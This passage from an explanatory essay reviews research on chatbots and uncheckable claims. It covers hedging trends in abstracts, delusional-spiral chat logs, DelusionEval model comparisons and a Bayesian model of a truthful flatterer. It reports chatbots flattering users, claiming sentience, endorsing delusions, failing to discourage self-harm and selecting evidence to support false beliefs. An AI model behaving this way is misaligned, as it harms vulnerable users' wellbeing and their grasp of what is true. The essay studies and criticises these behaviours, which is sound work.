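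Zyskind's more thorough remedy uses software to build an answer from the model's separate judgements instead of asking the model for a better one. The software follows a template that gives the verdict first and then what the closest paper leaves open. This raised the share of GPT-6 Astra's answers that plainly called an open question open from 8 to 95 per cent. When all six systems worked from the same papers, telling them to begin with their judgement raised the average share only from 52 to 63 per cent, because later sentences still made the question sound partly answered. The average for the rebuilt answers was 92 per cent. Other AI models, standing in for researchers, then read the rebuilt answers with mixed results, so it isn't clear how much the change would help people.

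The same approach could work for grounding flags. With access to the source, a model would first label each claim it planned to include, and software would then insert the flags. Copying structured tags from the source would be risky, because a "checked" tag from the dulaglutide trial could end up on the broader claim about the drug, which the trial didn't test.

### Fewer hedges in machine-learning abstracts

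If models strip caution from the texts they edit, the effect might show in published research. Jang, Lee and Choi (2026), in *SciZoom*, collected 44,946 papers from four machine-learning conferences between 2020 and 2025 and compared those from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In the abstracts, the frequency of ten hedging words, such as "may", "suggest" and "likely", fell by 22.8 per cent, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. With an average abstract of 177 words, that is a fall from about one hedge in every three abstracts to one in every four. The frequency of assertive words such as "prove" and "outperform" barely changed.

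The use of hedges fell by 31.1 per cent at NeurIPS and 20.7 per cent at ICLR, the two conferences with papers from both periods, so a different mix of conferences doesn't explain the decline. Jang and colleagues argue that a change in research norms would also have made assertive words more common, and that the selective loss of hedges fits editing by language models. This argument is weaker than it looks, because reviewers could grow tired of "may" without wanting to see "prove" more often.

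The comparison also doesn't identify which authors used a model. According to Jang and colleagues, an earlier study estimated that models had substantially modified about 22.5 per cent of computer science abstracts by September 2024. Even if those abstracts had lost every hedge, the overall rate would have fallen by only about 22.5 per cent, so at that level of use something else must have contributed to the decline. The share of modified abstracts may well be higher in machine learning or in 2025, and people may also have begun to imitate models' style.

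Machine-learning researchers also turned to new subjects during these years, and the analysis did not adjust for that. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found large differences in hedging between fields, with fewer hedges in two journals where much of the content may be formal mathematics. A yearly count would show whether the decline began before ChatGPT, and comparing authors' drafts with the model-edited versions would directly test whether model editing caused it.

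The decline is even weaker evidence that authors less often flag claims that can't be checked empirically. The phrase "we speculate that" contains none of the ten words, so authors could be flagging their guesses as often as before.

### From physics to private cosmology

In early 2025, an accountant named Eugene Torres began using a chatbot for office work. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. Allan Brooks, another user, came to believe he had made a fundamental discovery in mathematics. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) describe both cases as delusional spirals, in which long conversations with a chatbot leave someone highly confident in an outlandish belief.

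*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbot conversations. The logs contain 391,562 messages, mostly from conversations with GPT-4o. Nine of the 19 people's logs involved new pseudoscientific theories, for instance about travelling faster than light. One user went from supposed discoveries in mathematics and physics to founding a church and writing at length as a prophet.

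The researchers defined 28 behaviours and had a model look for each one in every message. In 37.5 per cent of its messages, the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation, and in 21.2 per cent it claimed or implied that it was sentient. The chatbot often rephrased the user's idea, extended it and then declared it important, which can make a guess sound like a result. After a message in which the chatbot misrepresented its sentience, the rest of the conversation was on average over 50 per cent longer than after other messages, though this is a correlation and either could have led to the other.

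These are severe cases from people who came forward, so the percentages don't describe ordinary use. The model's labels matched those of most human raters on 77.9 per cent of a sample of 560 messages, but for some behaviours agreement was little better than chance. None of the 28 definitions covers when a conversation moves to claims that can't be checked, so the study can't show how often either side marked that change.

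Claims within a story need no flag, but a conversation can move from fiction to claims about the real world without anything marking the change. This happened to one participant, who began by writing fiction with the chatbot and ended up believing that it was a sentient version of one of the characters. A model should therefore repeat that something is fiction when a user starts using it to reason about the real world.

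### Changes from turn to turn

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had the model Kimi K2 play a user who brought up conspiracies, signs of mania or home-made scientific theories. It held 56 conversations of 20 turns with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, half through the chat website and half through the programming interface that researchers normally use. Research assistants graded each reply for four helpful behaviours, such as pushing back, and four harmful ones, such as treating a delusion as true.

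In one conversation about vaccines, ChatGPT-4o offered to draft a "fictional" memo from a whistleblower as a "thought experiment". It then remarked that the memo "looks and reads like a real internal leak". The offer clearly flagged the memo as fiction, but the later remark weakened that flag.

On the website, ChatGPT-5 showed about a third as much harmful behaviour as ChatGPT-4o, but it still flattered the user nearly once per turn, more often than it pushed back. Both models referred the user to outside help about equally often, but ChatGPT-4o did so most around the fourth turn and less afterwards, while ChatGPT-5 did so more as the conversation went on. Grounding flags should also become more frequent as a conversation goes on, because a user who has built twenty steps on a guess needs a reminder more than one who has just made the guess.

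ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the website, even though OpenAI offered the API version for studying the chat product. In August 2025, ChatGPT-5, also tested through the API, showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour, but by October the proportions had reversed. The two graders agreed only moderately on individual replies, but replacing either with a judge model didn't change the main findings. A developer who tests flags only through the API, or only before release, may be measuring behaviour that users never see.

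### Newer models in the same conversations

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) compares more models, using a test built from the real transcripts of 18 users. The test has 677 conversation histories, 589 of them distinct, and each covers up to 20 messages that show one of 16 harmful or protective behaviours. The model under test receives the original conversation up to a user message and writes the next reply. A judge model scores the reply, and the software then discards it and moves on to the next point in the original transcript.

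Three of the behaviours matter most for grounding. "Metaphysical themes" means the chatbot brings awakening, emergence or consciousness into its own claims. "Endorses delusion" means it supports a belief that is physically, logically or socially implausible. "Grand significance" has the same meaning as in the study of the logs. The table shows the percentage of replies with each behaviour.

| Source of the replies | Metaphysical themes | Endorses delusion | Grand significance |
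|---|---|---|---|
| Original transcripts | 92.6 | 85.4 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 80.6 | 36.7 | 45.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 85.3 | 62.3 | 49.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.5 | 32.1 | 33.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.8 | 12.3 | 22.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.1 | 1.2 | 6.7 |

The researchers chose different conversations for each column because they showed that column's behaviour, so high figures for the original transcripts are expected. Comparing the improvement across columns is more informative. GPT-5.4 almost never endorsed a delusion, but it still brought metaphysical themes into two out of five replies. Developers seem to have been better at stopping models from agreeing with plainly false claims than at stopping talk that no evidence could contradict.

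That reading needs caution because the test doesn't record flags. A reply that discusses consciousness and says clearly that no observation could settle the matter might still count as metaphysical. Across all the models, 18.4 per cent of the replies in that category were refusals, which protect the user but don't explain what kind of claim is involved.

Neither a larger model nor longer reasoning solved the problem. The small Qwen3.5 9B had lower rates than the much larger Qwen model on most measures, though it also hardly ever discouraged self-harm. Asking GPT-5.4 to reason longer made no reliable difference to delusional behaviour. Some reasoning traces from the larger Qwen model show how a distinction can be left out of the reply. In one, the model wrote that it shouldn't claim to be sentient "in a scientific sense" but was alive "within the narrative", a qualification that users who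 read only the reply need but would not see.

Adding 100 messages before the test began raised GPT-5.4's rate of delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points, even after Moore and colleagues controlled for how often the chatbot had already behaved that way. With 350 more messages, it failed to discourage self-harm in 41.1 per cent of cases where a user expressed suicidal thoughts, up from 30.0 per cent.

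### A flatterer that tells only the truth

All of this might suggest that accurate claims with accurate flags would be enough. Chandra and colleagues built a mathematical model of a conversation that shows why they might not be. The user in it is an ideal reasoner, who updates beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. The user wants to know whether vaccines are safe, which in the model they are, and starts out thinking that both answers are equally likely. Each round has four steps:

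1. The user voices an opinion, choosing "safe" or "dangerous" with a probability equal to the current belief in it.
2. The chatbot sees two pieces of evidence. Each has a 60 per cent chance of favouring the truth and a 40 per cent chance of favouring the false answer.
3. The chatbot reports one of them. An impartial chatbot picks at random, while a flatterer picks whatever best supports the opinion that the user has just voiced.
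4. The user updates, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

A flatterer that may invent evidence can obviously mislead. The more surprising case is one that reports only real evidence. If the user says "dangerous", this flatterer can support that opinion whenever at least one of the two items does, which happens with probability 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. If the user says "safe", it reports something against safety only when both items point that way, with probability 0.4² = 0.16. For a user whose belief in "dangerous" is b, the chance that the next report favours it is therefore

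0.64b + 0.16(1 − b) = 0.16 + 0.48b.

This chance is more than one half once b exceeds about 0.71. Above that, true reports move the user further from the truth on average. Each report changes the odds by a factor of 1.5, so a user who starts at even odds passes 0.71 once misleading reports outnumber helpful ones by three, and reaches 99 per cent confidence once they outnumber them by twelve. With an impartial chatbot, the chance stays at 0.4 whatever the user believes, so the evidence tends towards the truth in the long run.

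Chandra and colleagues varied how often a chatbot flattered users instead of answering impartially, and simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each setting. They counted how many users ever became 99 per cent sure of the false answer. Limiting the flattering chatbot to true statements made this less common, but it still happened reliably more often than with an impartial chatbot, even when only one reply in ten was flattery.

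Warning users also helped a good deal. A warned user knows that the chatbot may flatter and estimates how often it does so from its replies, which made constant flattery easy to spot. But the effect remained even when the warning was combined with the restriction to true statements. The truthful flatterer did more damage to warned users than the one that could invent evidence, probably because selective use of facts is harder to detect. Torres and Brooks both came to suspect their chatbots of flattery but kept talking to them.

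The simulation can't predict how common such spirals are, because its numbers are arbitrary and no real user reasons so perfectly. It does show that a chatbot can mislead a user even when no single statement is at fault. Every report from the truthful flatterer would deserve the label "checked" and need no flag. The selection of reports misleads the user, and a flag on a single claim can't show what the chatbot left out. A model that has mentioned several findings in favour of a user's theory should therefore say what counts against it, or that it hasn't looked.

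Flags have a more direct use when the user's theory can't be checked at all. No observation is more likely if such a theory is true than if it is false, so no observation would change an ideal reasoner's confidence in it. A user who becomes more certain of a private cosmology must be treating something else as evidence, perhaps the chatbot's praise or the elegance of the equations. A flag such as "This fits your idea, but it would fit the opposite just as well" addresses that mistake.

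### Testing flags over many turns

A tester can check whether flags become less frequent during a conversation by plotting the share of uncheckable claims that are flagged at each turn. A falling line is the clearest sign of loss, and an average over the whole conversation would hide it. The tester can separate the effect of length from the effect of subject with the replay method from *DelusionEval*, which keeps the user's last message the same and puts 0, 100 or 350 earlier messages before it.

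A model can also lose a flag by later treating the flagged guess as a premise. Suppose that at turn 5 a model flags "consciousness may shape the geometry of space" as impossible to check, and at turn 40 the user asks for an equation that describes the effect. If the model supplies one without mentioning that the original idea can't be checked, it has lost the flag, even if every step of the algebra is correct. Testers can plant such claims early and ask questions that depend on them at set intervals. A flag at turn 40 would count as a pass only if it covered the premise, not just the new equation.

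The remedies whose effects have been measured reduce the harm but don't end it. Newer versions of ChatGPT endorse delusions less, and in the simulation both truthfulness and warnings lowered the number of spirals. Moore and colleagues recommend that general-purpose chatbots not claim sentience or express love for users, but they could not test the effect.

Another possible remedy, based on Zyskind's separate checks, has not been tested in conversations. Software could periodically give the main claims to a fresh copy of the model, without the user's praise or the preceding forty turns, and ask for each claim's grounding level. The chatbot would then have to repeat any flag it had dropped. The fresh copy would also need to search for evidence against the user's theory, because the claims from a one-sided conversation would leave that evidence out.
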